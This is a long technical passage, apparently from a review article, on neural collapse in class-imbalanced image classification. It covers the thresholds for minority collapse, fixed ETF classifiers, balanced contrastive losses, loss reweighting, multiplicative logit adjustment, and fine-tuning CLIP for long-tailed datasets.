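This threshold comes from weighing the benefit of separating the rare classes' vectors against the drawback. The comparison starts with these vectors all in the same place and moves them apart slightly along new directions that form an ETF. Each rare class's classifier vector gains a component of length a, and each of the class's n_B feature vectors gains a component of length b in the same direction.

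- For each rare class, the loss falls by about (n_B/N) × ab, because the class makes up a share n_B/N of the training data.
- The penalties rise by λ_W a²/2 + n_B λ_H b²/2. With the cheapest balance between a and b, this equals λ√n_B × ab.

Separating the rare classes is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the penalty, which requires λ < √n_B/N. Adding common examples increases N, which shrinks the gain but doesn't change the penalty.

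Hong and Ling worked through a case with five common and five rare classes, 100 examples per rare class and λ = 0.005:

| Examples per common class | N | √n_B / N | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.0100 | Distinct |
| 200 | 1,500 | 0.0067 | Distinct |
| 300 | 2,000 | 0.0050 | Collapse begins |
| 500 | 3,000 | 0.0033 | Collapsed |

Collapse begins at an imbalance factor of only 3, although the rare classes have kept all their examples.

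They tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained for 2,000 passes through the data with an explicit penalty on the feature vectors. The network's outputs for the rare classes merged at about 300 examples per common class, as predicted. When they instead fixed the common classes at 500 examples each and varied λ, the outputs merged at the predicted value of 0.0033. The predicted threshold was also correct with three common and seven rare classes.

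The theory was less accurate in predicting the value of λ at which all classes, including the common ones, would collapse to one point. With three common classes of 500 examples and seven rare classes of 100, it predicted λ = 0.0102, but the collapse happened between 0.0086 and 0.0094.

Long-tailed datasets have many class sizes, not just two. Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derive a threshold for each class separately. They assume that features cannot be negative, which is true of many networks because their last internal layer replaces negative values with zero. In that model, class c collapses when

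n_c ≤ N² λ² × K/(K − 1)

All classes below this size have the same classifier vector. In CIFAR-100-LT, which has 10,847 images, a class of 5 images would collapse at a λ of about 0.0002, and a class of 500 at about 0.002.

### The arrangement below the threshold

Imbalance changes the arrangement even when no classes collapse. In *Imbalance Trouble*, Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022) showed that as the penalties approach zero, the optimal model gives every training example the same margin, whether its class is common or rare. With K classes, the correct logit is 1 − 1/K and every other logit is −1/K, up to a common scale.

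The logits are the same for every class, but the vectors that produce them differ in length. The penalty has one term for each class's classifier vector and one for each example's feature vector. It is therefore lower when common classes have long classifier vectors and short feature vectors, and rare classes have short classifier vectors and long feature vectors.

The angles change too. Suppose half the classes are common and half are rare, with imbalance factor R, and let s = √((R + 1)/2). The cosine between the classifier vectors of two rare classes is then

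(s − 2) / (K − 2 + s)

The cosine between the vectors of two rare classes is −1/(K − 1) at R = 1, as in an ETF, and rises towards 1 as R grows. The vectors of the rare classes share a component that points away from the common classes, and this component grows faster than the ones that separate the rare classes from each other.

The table shows what their solution implies for ten classes, five of them rare:

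| Imbalance factor | Angle between common classifier vectors | Angle between rare classifier vectors | Angle between rare class means | Classifier length, common / rare | Class-mean length, rare / common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96° | 96° | 96° | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 98° | 88° | 101° | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 99° | 70° | 103° | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 99° | 48° | 104° | 3.0 | 5.2 |

The classifier vectors of the rare classes move closer together while their class means move slightly apart, so measuring one is no substitute for measuring the other. At an imbalance factor of 100, the angle between a class's classifier vector and its class mean is about 6 degrees for common classes and about 36 degrees for rare ones.

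In this limit, the rare classifier vectors coincide only if the imbalance is infinite. Hong and Ling's finite threshold applies when the penalties have a fixed strength, so the two results are consistent.

### Does more data restore the ETF?

Hong and Ling also prove that the arrangement returns to an ETF as the dataset grows, if the imbalance factor stays the same. They tested this with a ResNet-18 on five common and five rare classes, at an imbalance factor of 2. As the common classes grew from 500 to 5,500 images, the average cosines between the classes' logit vectors moved towards −1/9, the ETF value for ten classes.

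The result holds only if the penalty strength λ shrinks in proportion to 1/N. If λ stays fixed, the model predicts the opposite, because quadrupling the size of every class halves the threshold for minority collapse.

The result also seems to hold only for the logits. Hong and Ling state that the classifier vectors and class means converge to an ETF too, but their formulas imply that the classifier vectors keep the uneven lengths found by Thrampoulidis and colleagues. At an imbalance factor of 2, the classifier vectors of the common classes would stay about 17% longer than those of the rare ones, however large the dataset.

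### How far this applies to ordinary training

The penalties in Hong and Ling's example are much stronger than usual. With λ = 0.005, they set λ_W to 0.05, which is 100 times a typical weight decay of 0.0005. They also penalised the feature vectors directly, which ordinary training does not do.

Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on seven common and three rare classes, with an ordinary weight decay of 0.0005. The classifier vectors of the rare classes coincided at an imbalance factor of 5,000 on CIFAR-10 and 3,000 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. At those factors, each rare class had only one or two training images. In another network, a weight decay of 0.005 made the rare vectors coincide at a lower imbalance factor.

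The four usual benchmarks have imbalance factors between 100 and 996, so when weight decay is small, complete minority collapse is unlikely to explain poor accuracy on their rare classes. Partial crowding of those classes is a more plausible explanation. Strong weight decay improved the features in earlier experiments, but it could make crowding worse.

Accuracy can be poor even before the vectors fully coincide. Fang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST with 6 images per rare class and 6,000 per common class. It correctly classified 31% of the rare-class test images when there were three common classes, 34% with five and 6% with seven. These scores do not isolate the effect of the geometry, because class priors this uneven would lower recall on rare classes anyway.

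Ordinary training may also stop well before the network reaches the arrangement the theory predicts. Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks for 350 epochs on versions of CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Both architectures came closer to the predicted uneven arrangement than to an ETF. But they approached the predicted arrangement more slowly at higher imbalance, especially at a factor of 100, and the class means fitted it less well than the classifier vectors did.

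### What to measure on a trained network

The measurements need only the last layer's weights and one pass over the training images. It is best to average each quantity separately over head, medium and tail classes.

| Quantity | How to compute it | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Angles between classifier vectors | Cosine of w_j and w_k for each pair of classes | Higher cosines among tail classes mean crowding; values near 1 mean minority collapse. |
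| Angles between class means | Subtract the centre of all classes from each mean, then take cosines | A high cosine means that the features place two classes in a similar direction. |
| Within-class spread | Average squared distance of a class's features from their mean, divided by the average squared distance between class means | Values near zero mean that the class has collapsed to a point. |
| Lengths | Average length of each class's feature vectors; length of each classifier vector | Long classifier vectors for head classes, and long features for tail classes, are typical effects of imbalance. |
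| Alignment | Cosine of w_c and the centred mean of class c | Low values for tail classes mean that the last layer does not match the features. |

Averaging over all training images would put the centre close to the head classes, so Thrampoulidis and colleagues average the class means instead, with equal weight for each class. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) defines the centre the same way. Centring is essential when features cannot be negative, because the angle between two uncentred class means is then at most 90 degrees. Dang and colleagues show that a network with such features can have class means at exact right angles, and that these form an ETF after centring if their lengths are equal.

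Centring makes the class means sum to zero, so if their lengths are similar, their average cosine will be close to −1/(K − 1) however the classes are arranged. The variation between pairs is more informative than the average. For example, two rare classes with a cosine of 0.6 stand out when pairs are compared individually, but they barely change the average over the 4,950 pairs in a 100-class dataset.

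To get a single score, Thrampoulidis and colleagues put all the inner products between the vectors into a matrix G and compare it with the matrix G* of a reference arrangement:

‖ G/‖G‖ − G*/‖G*‖ ‖

The score is zero if the arrangements match, apart from rotation and overall scale. It is computed once against the ETF and once against the uneven arrangement. A network that is far from the ETF but close to the uneven arrangement behaves as the theory predicts for imbalanced data.

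Measured within-class spread tends to be too low when a class has few images. The mean of five feature vectors lies closer to those five than the true class mean does, so the average squared distance to it is about 20% too small. Dividing the sum of squared distances by n_c − 1 instead of n_c, the number of images in the class, corrects this. Rare classes also have little effect on the common measure of within-class collapse, because it averages over all images and most of those come from head classes.

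A network can depart from the ETF even when its training data are balanced. Zhu and colleagues, who tested their margin method on balanced data, report classifier vectors of nearly equal length whose angles do not form an ETF. Easy classes are further apart than hard ones. If possible, the measurements should therefore be compared with those of a network trained on a balanced subset of the same classes.

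The theory describes training images. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that features collapsed on training images but not on test images. A later section examines this problem.

### Recent measurements on long-tailed networks

Peng, Chen and Gu (2026), in *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?*, measured the lengths of feature vectors in networks trained by several methods on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT. In the cases they plotted, the feature vectors of tail classes were 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of head classes.

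The direction agrees with the theory, but the ratio is smaller than the table's 2.9 for an imbalance factor of 100. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the table gives the lengths of centred class means, while Peng and colleagues measured whole feature vectors. Any component shared by all classes would bring the ratio closer to 1. Hasegawa and Sato's weight-decay networks showed a larger difference, a factor of two to five.

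Tail features are not always longer. In the model of Dang and colleagues, the squared length of a class mean is proportional to M_c/√n_c, where M_c is the margin of class c. Dividing by √n_c makes the mean longer as the class gets smaller, but close to the collapse threshold the margin approaches zero, and so does the length. Unusually short features for the rarest classes may therefore be a warning sign of collapse.

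Peng and colleagues also split the variation within each class into a part that affects the logits and a part that does not. A change in the feature vector at right angles to every classifier vector leaves all the logits the same. With 512 features and 100 classes, at least 412 dimensions have no effect on the logits. Tail classes often varied more than head classes in the part with no effect. A large total spread for a rare class may therefore do little harm to its accuracy, so it is worth measuring the spread again using only the part of each feature vector that affects the logits.

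The shape of a rare class's spread is almost impossible to measure. Five images can show variation in at most four directions, even if the class varies in many more. Peng and colleagues estimated the spread of each class separately on CIFAR-100-LT and found a median effective rank of about 3.3, meaning that about three directions accounted for most of the measured variation. Scaling all feature vectors to length one and then pooling the classes raised the effective rank to about 115.

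Hwang and colleagues found that within-class spread increased steadily from head to tail classes. They trained their networks with a method designed to let tail classes keep more spread, so this is weak evidence about ordinary networks. They argue that some spread is good for rare classes, and prove in a simplified model that shrinking a class with few enough examples to a single point in feature space raises its test error. But in the proof they assume that more spread reduces the error from having few examples, which is much of what they need to show.

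## Imposing an even arrangement of classes

Imbalanced training tends to crowd the classifier vectors of rare classes together. Several research teams have therefore tried to force a more even arrangement on the network, usually an ETF, in which every pair of classes is equally far apart. Some fix the last layer in advance, while others give each class a target, add a penalty or choose the loss weights to suit. (A later section tests whether the even arrangement itself is what improves accuracy.)

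### A last layer that never changes

The most direct method chooses the classifier vectors before training and never updates them. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning* (2022), start with K vectors, each with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. They subtract the average of these vectors, scale the results to equal length, and rotate them at random into the feature space:

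W = √(K/(K − 1)) × U (I − J/K)

Here I is the identity matrix, J is a K-by-K matrix of ones, and U is a random rotation. The columns of W are the classifier vectors, which stay fixed while the rest of the network trains. In ordinary training, the many images of common classes push the vectors of all rare classes in similar directions, and fixing the vectors prevents this collapse.

Yang and colleagues prove that, with this last layer and a cap on the length of feature vectors, the loss is lowest when every training image's feature vector points along the classifier vector for its class. This holds however rare the class is, because each image's loss depends only on its own feature vector when the last layer is fixed.

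The proof uses an unconstrained feature model, but in a real network, common classes still dominate the updates to the earlier layers, which all classes share. To counter this, Yang and colleagues set the length of each classifier vector according to the class frequencies. The last layer in their experiments therefore has the angles of an ETF but not its equal lengths, and part of any gain may come from this adjustment.

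They also replace cross-entropy with a squared loss. If the classifier vectors have length one and the cap on feature length is also one, it is

½ (w_y · h − 1)²

This loss only pulls a feature vector towards the classifier vector of its own class. Cross-entropy also pushes it away from the other classifier vectors, which can send it in a poor direction. For example, if the feature vector lies close to the wrong classifier vector, most of the update moves it away from that vector and little moves it towards the right one.

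The table shows accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10-LT at two imbalance factors, with and without Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images.

| | 200 | 100 | 200, Mixup | 100, Mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned last layer, cross-entropy | 66.1 | 71.0 | 67.3 | 72.8 |
| Learned last layer, class weights | 66.8 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 73.9 |
| Fixed ETF, cross-entropy | 60.4 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| Fixed ETF, squared loss | 68.4 | 73.0 | 71.9 | 76.5 |

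Fixing the last layer without changing the loss lowered accuracy by about 6 points in three of the four tests. With the squared loss, the fixed layer beat both baselines in every test. Both losses have the same optimum in theory, so the theorem cannot explain the 11-point difference between them, and the path of training must matter too.

On ImageNet-LT, the fixed layer mainly made training faster. After 90 passes through the data, a ResNet-50 scored 41.8% with the fixed layer and squared loss, compared with 34.6% for ordinary training. After 180 passes, the scores were 44.7% and 44.3%. Balanced Softmax reached 51.1% on this dataset in tests by Menon and colleagues, so the fixed layer does not seem to replace a correction for class frequencies.

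The gain also depended on the network. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the method gained 2.3 points with a ResNet but only 0.2 with a DenseNet, another standard image network.

### Building the vectors and learning a rotation

Kasarla and colleagues also proposed fixed, maximally separated vectors in 2022, and build them one class at a time. Two classes get the numbers 1 and −1. To go from k classes to k + 1:

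1. Place the new class at (1, 0, ..., 0).
2. Multiply each old vector by √(1 − 1/k²).
3. Put −1/k in front of it as a new first coordinate.

For three classes, this gives (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. These vectors form an ETF in K − 1 dimensions, the fewest in which an ETF of K vectors can exist. The network's last layer multiplies its input by this fixed matrix, and ordinary softmax and cross-entropy follow. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that cross-entropy with a fixed ETF can do badly when the imbalance is severe.

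An ETF fixes the angles between class vectors but not their overall orientation, and a random orientation may not suit the features that the network learns easily. In 2023, Peifeng and colleagues let the network learn a rotation R and used R w_c as the vector for class c. The rotation keeps all lengths and angles the same.

*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* lists higher scores for the rotating version than for Yang and colleagues' method, with 53.1% against 45.3% on CIFAR-100-LT and 53.3% against 44.7% on ImageNet-LT. But the scores come from separate studies with different training procedures, so we can't tell from them how much the rotation contributed. Under the unconstrained feature model, the rotation should bring no benefit, because a network that can place its features anywhere could rotate them instead.

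### Why contrastive training favours common classes

Contrastive training works on the feature vectors directly. It pulls images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes apart. For an image with feature vector h, scaled to length one, the supervised version of the loss is

−(1/|P|) Σ_(p in P) log [ exp(γ h·h_p) / Σ_a exp(γ h·h_a) ]

where P is the set of other images of the same class, the sum over a covers all other images, and γ is a fixed scale. The numerator produces the pull and the denominator the push.

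The denominator has one term per image, so a class with 500 images has 100 times as many terms as a class with 5. Suppose γ is 4, and h is at a right angle to every image of the common class but has a cosine of 0.5 with every image of the rare class. Each common image adds exp(0) = 1 to the denominator, for a total of 500, and each rare image adds exp(2) ≈ 7.4, for a total of 37. The rare class is much closer to h and more likely to be confused with it, yet it contributes only 7% of the push from these two classes.

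Training therefore moves every class away from the common classes but does little to separate the rare ones from each other. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which contrastive training on imbalanced data led to a form of minority collapse.

Balanced contrastive learning (BCL), proposed by a different team in 2022, averages within each class before adding up the classes. The denominator becomes

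Σ_j (1/n_j) Σ_(x in class j) exp(γ h·x)

In the example, the common class now adds 1 and the rare class 7.4, so the rare class contributes 88% of the push. In practice, n_j is the number of images of class j in the current batch. Most batches are missing many rare classes, so BCL also adds a learned representative vector for every class.

Li and colleagues prove that a loss of this kind has an ETF as its optimum. They assume that the feature vectors have length one and at least K − 1 dimensions, and that the averages cover the whole dataset. Their experiments nearly met the last condition by using batches of 8,192 images on training sets cut to about 8,200, and they trained for 5,000 passes. On CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the average cosine between class means was −0.110, compared with −0.111 for an ETF. A network trained on batches of a few hundred images may end up much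 further from an ETF.

Chen and colleagues reported that BCL scored almost 14 points higher than ordinary cross-entropy on CIFAR-100-LT. The balanced contrastive loss probably accounts for only part of this difference, because BCL also trains its classifier with a prior correction and uses strong image augmentation.

### Preset targets for each class

Targeted supervised contrastive learning (TSC), also from 2022, chooses the positions of the classes in advance:

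1. Before training, spread K points as evenly as possible over a sphere in feature space.
2. During training, assign each class to a point so that the class means are as close as possible to their points overall.
3. Add a term to the contrastive loss that pulls each image towards the point for its class.

The points can be spread out even when the feature space has too few dimensions for an ETF. The matching in the second step also means the network doesn't have to move a class across the sphere to reach an arbitrary target.

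The natural baseline is an earlier method called KCL, which compares each image with the same number of images from its own class, whatever the size of the class. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Deep Long-tailed Learning*, list these accuracies (%):

| | KCL | TSC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, imbalance factor 100 | 77.6 | 79.7 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, imbalance factor 100 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
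| ImageNet-LT | 51.5 | 52.4 |

It is unclear whether the targets helped rare classes. TSC's tail recall on ImageNet-LT is 30.4%. Liu and colleagues report 29.5% for KCL, but the *Inverse Problem* paper reports 30.9% for KCL, which would make TSC slightly worse.

### Penalties on spread and angles

Liu and colleagues keep the last layer trainable and add two penalties to the ordinary loss. One pulls each feature vector towards the mean of its class:

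L_W = Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_(i in class c) ‖h_i − μ_c‖²

Dividing by n_c stops the large classes from dominating the sum. The other penalty finds the nearest neighbour of each class mean, measured by angle, and rewards the network for widening that angle:

L_B = −(1/K) Σ_c min_(d≠c) angle(μ_c − μ, μ_d − μ)

where μ is the average of the class means. If the feature space has enough dimensions, L_B is lowest when all the angles equal those of an ETF. The full loss is the ordinary loss plus λ_1 L_W + λ_2 L_B. On CIFAR-100-LT the researchers used λ_1 = 0.01 and λ_2 = 0.5, and switched the penalties on halfway through training.

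Their theoretical argument treats the balanced test set as a case of label shift. If each class shrinks to the same point in training and testing, the two sets of features differ only in how common each class is, which is the smallest difference any method can achieve. The argument depends on the collapse carrying over to new images. The bound they use for this has an error term that shrinks as 1/√n_c, so it is weakest for the rarest classes.

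They also measured the angles between class means on CIFAR-10-LT. With ordinary training, three pairs of classes were only about 50 degrees apart, compared with 96 degrees in an ETF. If the classes are in the dataset's usual order, these pairs are ships and aeroplanes, trucks and cars, and dogs and cats. Visual similarity, which the unconstrained feature model leaves out, therefore seems to explain much of the crowding. With the penalties, all pairs were close to 96 degrees apart.

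The size of the gain is unclear. In one table, adding both penalties to deferred class weights raises accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT from 42.4% to 48.6%. Another table, for what looks like the same comparison, gives 42.5% and 45.7%. On CIFAR-10-LT, the gain is 6.8 points in one table and 2.2 in the other. The larger gains may come from baselines trained without Mixup or with less weight decay. The researchers used a weight decay of 0.005, ten times a typical value, and weight decay alone raised accuracy by 7.5 points in the CIFAR-100-LT experiments described earlier.

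The tests that add the penalties to existing methods, using each method's original settings, are more convincing. Adding the penalties to logit adjustment raised accuracy from 43.9% to 44.6% on CIFAR-100-LT and from 51.1% to 53.2% on ImageNet-LT.

These overall gains may not reach rare classes. On ImageNet-LT, adding penalties to deferred weights raised head recall from 52.6% to 67.1% but lowered tail recall from 31.5% to 29.0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced batches then raised tail recall to 35.4%.

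### The attraction-repulsion loss

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Collapse Inspired Attraction-Repulsion-Balanced Loss for Imbalanced Learning*, object that nothing guarantees that classifier vectors of fixed length leave the features unharmed. They let the vectors learn and change the loss instead. Their aim is to balance the attraction that a classifier vector gets from its own class against the repulsion from other classes. The loss for an image of class y is

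−log [ exp(z_y) / Σ_c (n_c/n_y) exp(z_c) ]

Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by n_y gives

−log [ n_y exp(z_y) / Σ_c n_c exp(z_c) ]

which is exactly Balanced Softmax. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier loss has a similar formula but derive theirs from the geometry. The method is therefore a prior correction and should not count as separate evidence for imposing an ETF.

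Their derivation does help explain how Balanced Softmax changes training. In the simplified starting point described earlier, the first update of ordinary training lowered the logits of small classes. With Balanced Softmax, the probability used in the loss starts at n_c/N for each class, so attraction and repulsion cancel exactly, even for a class with 5 images.

The equivalence also shows how much results depend on training details. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, Liu and colleagues list 47.2% for the attraction-repulsion loss. That is 6.5 points above the score Terven and colleagues measured for the same formula under the name Balanced Softmax, and about 3 points below the score of Ren and colleagues.

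### Giving rare classes more room

The penalty L_W shrinks every class, but a rare class may already look too compact because it has so few images. In 2020, *Deep Representation Learning on Long-Tailed Data* proposed surrounding each rare-class image with a "feature cloud" of artificial feature vectors, which gives rare classes the same spread as common ones.

The method measures how much the angle between an image's feature vector and the centre of its class varies. Suppose the standard deviation of this angle is 10 degrees in common classes and 6 degrees in a rare one. Because variances add, the cloud needs a variance of 10² − 6² = 64, or a standard deviation of 8 degrees, to give the rare class the same spread as the common ones. The network must then classify the whole cloud correctly, which pushes other classes further away from the rare class.

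This assumes that rare classes vary as much as common ones. It also transfers only the amount of variation, not its directions. For example, if leopards vary mainly in pose and the cloud spreads in all directions, much of the reserved space may be of little use. The method was developed for recognising people and faces, where each class is one person, so similar variation across classes is more plausible than for objects or species.

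### Averaging the loss class by class

Li and colleagues show that one can also obtain an ETF in theory by averaging the loss within each class before averaging over the classes:

(1/K) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_(i in class c) loss(i)

They prove that, whatever the class sizes, this loss is lowest when the feature vectors of each class coincide with its classifier vector and the classifier vectors form an ETF. This holds because all images of a class share one feature vector at the optimum, so the average loss of the class equals the loss on any one of them. The problem is therefore the same as for a balanced dataset with one image per class.

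The proof assumes that feature vectors can move freely, that feature and classifier vectors have length one, and that the feature space has at least K − 1 dimensions. Because the lengths are fixed, the logits are bounded, so the weights do not lose their effect as they do in the maximum-margin theory described earlier.

The experiments used networks trained for 800 passes through CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT without weight decay or image augmentation. In one example, on CIFAR-10-LT with an imbalance factor of 100 and a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, the cosines between classes differed by less than 0.024. When the loss averaged over all images instead, the cosines ranged from about −0.3 between common classes to 0.1 between rare ones.

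The arrangement was less even on CIFAR-100-LT. For a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy, the cosines between classifier vectors and the means of other classes averaged −0.010, as in an ETF, but their standard deviation was 0.07, so some pairs of classes were clearly closer than others.

Averaging class by class is the same as inverse-frequency weighting, up to a constant factor. Li and colleagues call this the optimal way to rebalance a loss for reaching neural collapse, and note that nobody has proved that logit adjustment leads to an ETF. Yet inverse-frequency weights often reduce accuracy. In the *Inverse Problem* paper, they changed accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT as follows:

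| Imbalance factor | Ordinary loss | Inverse-frequency weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45.5% | 47.7% |
| 100 | 41.6% | 38.2% |
| 200 | 36.8% | 25.3% |

The theorem describes how training images are arranged at the optimum. It does not establish whether ordinary training reaches that optimum, or whether the features a network learns along the way work well on new images.

### Weights that equalise class losses

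The *Inverse Problem* paper takes a different route to the weights. In an ETF, all classes have the same average loss. The method therefore looks for class weights that make the weighted losses equal. If L_c is the average loss of class c and L the average over all classes, it chooses ω_c to minimise

(ω_c L_c − L)² + α (ω_c − ω_c⁰)²

where ω_c⁰ is a starting weight, usually 1, and α controls how far the new weight may move from it. The solution is

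ω_c = (L × L_c + α ω_c⁰) / (L_c² + α)

The method recalculates these weights for each batch, then multiplies them by a second factor that is larger for classes that have appeared in few batches.

One gap in the theory is that equal class losses do not imply an ETF. A network that gives every class a probability of 1/K for every image has equal losses but has learned nothing. The paper proves only that a network whose class losses stay unequal cannot reach an ETF.

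Equalising the weighted losses also does not equalise the losses themselves. With α = 0, the weight is L/L_c. If a common class has a loss of 0.5 and a rare class a loss of 2, their weights are 2.5 and 0.625. Both weighted losses are then 1.25, but the class the network fits worse gets the smaller weight. Only the second factor, based on how often a class appears, directly favours rare classes.

Even so, the method works better than several other weighting rules. On CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 100, the batch weights alone raised accuracy from 41.6% to 46.7%, the second factor alone to 45.4%, and both together to 47.9%. The best of the other rules reached 45.4%. This may be because L_c averages over the images of a class, so every class in a batch may count equally before the weights apply.

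On ImageNet-LT, the method raised accuracy from 44.1% to 46.4%, but tail recall was still only 8.3%. It helped the tail more when added to GLMC, a method based on mixing images. Tail recall rose from 30.4% to 38.8%, while head recall fell from 70.1% to 67.2%.

### Multiplying logits after training

Geometry can also guide a correction to a finished network. Multiplicative logit adjustment, which Kim and Kim proposed in 2020, divides each logit by a power of the class size and predicts the class with the largest value of

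z_c / n_c^γ

Subtracting the log prior shifts a logit by a fixed amount, which matters less for images with long feature vectors because their logits are larger. Division instead turns the boundary between two classes towards the common class by the same angle for every image.

Hasegawa and Sato (2025), in *Multiplicative Logit Adjustment Approximates Neural-Collapse-Aware Decision Boundary Adjustment*, justify this by estimating how far new images spread. They assume that the classifier vectors form an ETF and that the training images of each class have collapsed to one point. New images of the class scatter around that point. If all class means are equally long, the chance that a new image lies more than an angle θ away is at most about

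A / (θ √n_c)

where A is the same for all classes and the formula leaves out a slowly varying logarithm. Rare classes may therefore spread further, so the boundary should be further from them.

Hasegawa and Sato place the boundary between two classes so that its angle to each is proportional to 1/√n_c. For a common class of 500 images and a rare class of 5, whose vectors are about 90 degrees apart, this puts the boundary about 8 degrees from the common class and 82 from the rare one. They state that this rule minimises the sum of the two error bounds, but that appears to be a mistake. The rule makes the two bounds equal. Minimising their sum gives angles proportional to 1/n_c^(1/4), or about 22 and 69 degrees, and lowers the sum by about a fifth. The LDAM margin rule, which comes from a similar bound, also uses the fourth root.

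Either rule leads to multiplicative adjustment. For a feature vector between two classifier vectors at right angles, at an angle θ from the common one, the two logits are proportional to cos θ and sin θ. After the adjustment they are equal when

tan θ = (n_rare / n_common)^γ

With γ = 1/2, θ is 5.7 degrees, reasonably close to the intended 8. The approximation holds only for many classes, because the vectors of an ETF are not nearly at right angles when there are few.

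Hasegawa and Sato trained networks with a fixed ETF as the last layer and corrected them afterwards. The table shows test recall (%) on CIFAR-100-LT (imbalance factor 100) and ImageNet-LT.

| | Head | Medium | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100-LT, no correction | 77.9 | 46.8 | 15.3 | 47.6 |
| Subtraction, tuned | 75.6 | 49.2 | 25.2 | 50.7 |
| Division, γ = 0.5 | 75.6 | 52.3 | 27.1 | 52.4 |
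| Division, tuned | 73.2 | 52.8 | 30.9 | 53.0 |
| ImageNet-LT, no correction | 68.1 | 43.0 | 17.0 | 49.1 |
| Subtraction, tuned | 63.1 | 48.7 | 36.7 | 52.6 |
| Division, γ = 0.5 | 38.9 | 44.0 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Division, tuned | 62.4 | 49.3 | 36.0 | 52.6 |

On CIFAR-100-LT, division was about 2 points better than subtraction, and the lead was again 2 points with an imbalance factor of 200. The two methods tied on ImageNet-LT and were practically equal on CIFAR-10-LT and on Helena, a tabular dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet-LT, the theoretical value of γ overcorrected so strongly that accuracy fell below that of the uncorrected network.

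The best γ was about 0.7 on CIFAR-100-LT and 0.2 on ImageNet-LT, so neither the square root nor the fourth root is a reliable guide. Hasegawa and Sato point out that the CIFAR-100-LT network had classified all its training images correctly, while the ImageNet-LT network had classified only 87% correctly. The theory requires the features to have collapsed, and those of the ImageNet-LT network probably had not.

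Tuning γ is therefore essential, but for rare classes it may be harder in practice than in these experiments. The CIFAR-100-LT experiments used 20 validation images per class, although the smallest classes had only about 5 training images. Someone with 25 labelled images of a rare class would probably do better to train on most of them.

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities, but it can change which logit is largest after each is divided by its class size. If an ordinary last layer produces only negative logits, division favours the common classes, because dividing by a larger number brings a logit closer to zero. With a fixed ETF and no biases, the logits always sum to zero, so the largest cannot be negative. For other networks, subtracting the average logit from each logit before dividing gives the same guarantee.

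## Starting from a pretrained model

Most of the networks discussed so far learned their features from the imbalanced dataset. An alternative is to start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, and fine-tune it by training it further on the new task. The pretrained features may already separate many of the rare classes, so fine-tuning can damage them as well as improve them.

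The usual example is CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions. Its image encoder and text encoder learn to give an image and its caption similar feature vectors. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training ("zero-shot") by comparing the photograph's feature vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat" and choosing the closest phrase.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares several amounts of fine-tuning. Its proposed method, LIFT (lightweight fine-tuning), trains the last layer and a small number of other parameters. All the trained versions in the table use Balanced Softmax and start from the same classifier vectors.

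| Test recall (%) | ImageNet-LT: head / tail / all | Places-LT: head / tail / all |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.2 / 67.7 / 68.3 | 38.3 / 45.9 / 40.2 |
| Last layer only | 77.6 / 68.0 / 74.4 | 49.1 / 48.2 / 49.4 |
| All parameters | 82.2 / 53.8 / 74.4 | 51.6 / 36.2 / 47.2 |
| LIFT | 81.3 / 73.4 / 78.3 | 51.7 / 50.9 / 52.2 |

Full fine-tuning improved head recall but left tail recall on ImageNet-LT 14 points below that of zero-shot CLIP. LIFT kept nearly all of the head gain and raised tail recall too.

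Full fine-tuning does less harm when the pretrained features suit the task poorly. On iNaturalist 2018, it reached a tail recall of 72.7%, while training only the last layer reached 62.1%. LIFT still did better than both, at 81.1%.

### Why full fine-tuning can hurt rare classes

After full fine-tuning on ImageNet-LT, the features of tail-class training images lay closer to their class means than those of test images did. Shi and colleagues argue that this breaks prior correction's assumption that p(x|y) is the same in training and test. The assumption still holds for the images themselves but fails for their features, because the network has adapted to the particular training images.

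For a given image, let ζ_c be the density of its features under class c in training, divided by their density under class c in use. For a network trained with the ordinary loss, the correct score for equal priors is then

z_c − log π_c − log ζ_c

The usual correction leaves out the last term. Suppose a new leopard photograph has features 20 times less probable among the training leopards than among leopards in general, and ζ is 1 for cats. Its leopard score is then too low by log 20, or 3.0. The prior correction between the largest and smallest ImageNet-LT classes is log 256, or 5.5, so the distortion would cancel more than half of that correction. ζ can't be estimated reliably for a class with five images, so LIFT is designed to prevent the distortion rather than correct for it.

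This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Shi and colleagues also report recall on the tail-class training images of ImageNet-LT:

| Tail recall (%) | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, best learning rate | 91.7 | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| All parameters, best learning rate | 72.8 | 52.1 | 20.7 |
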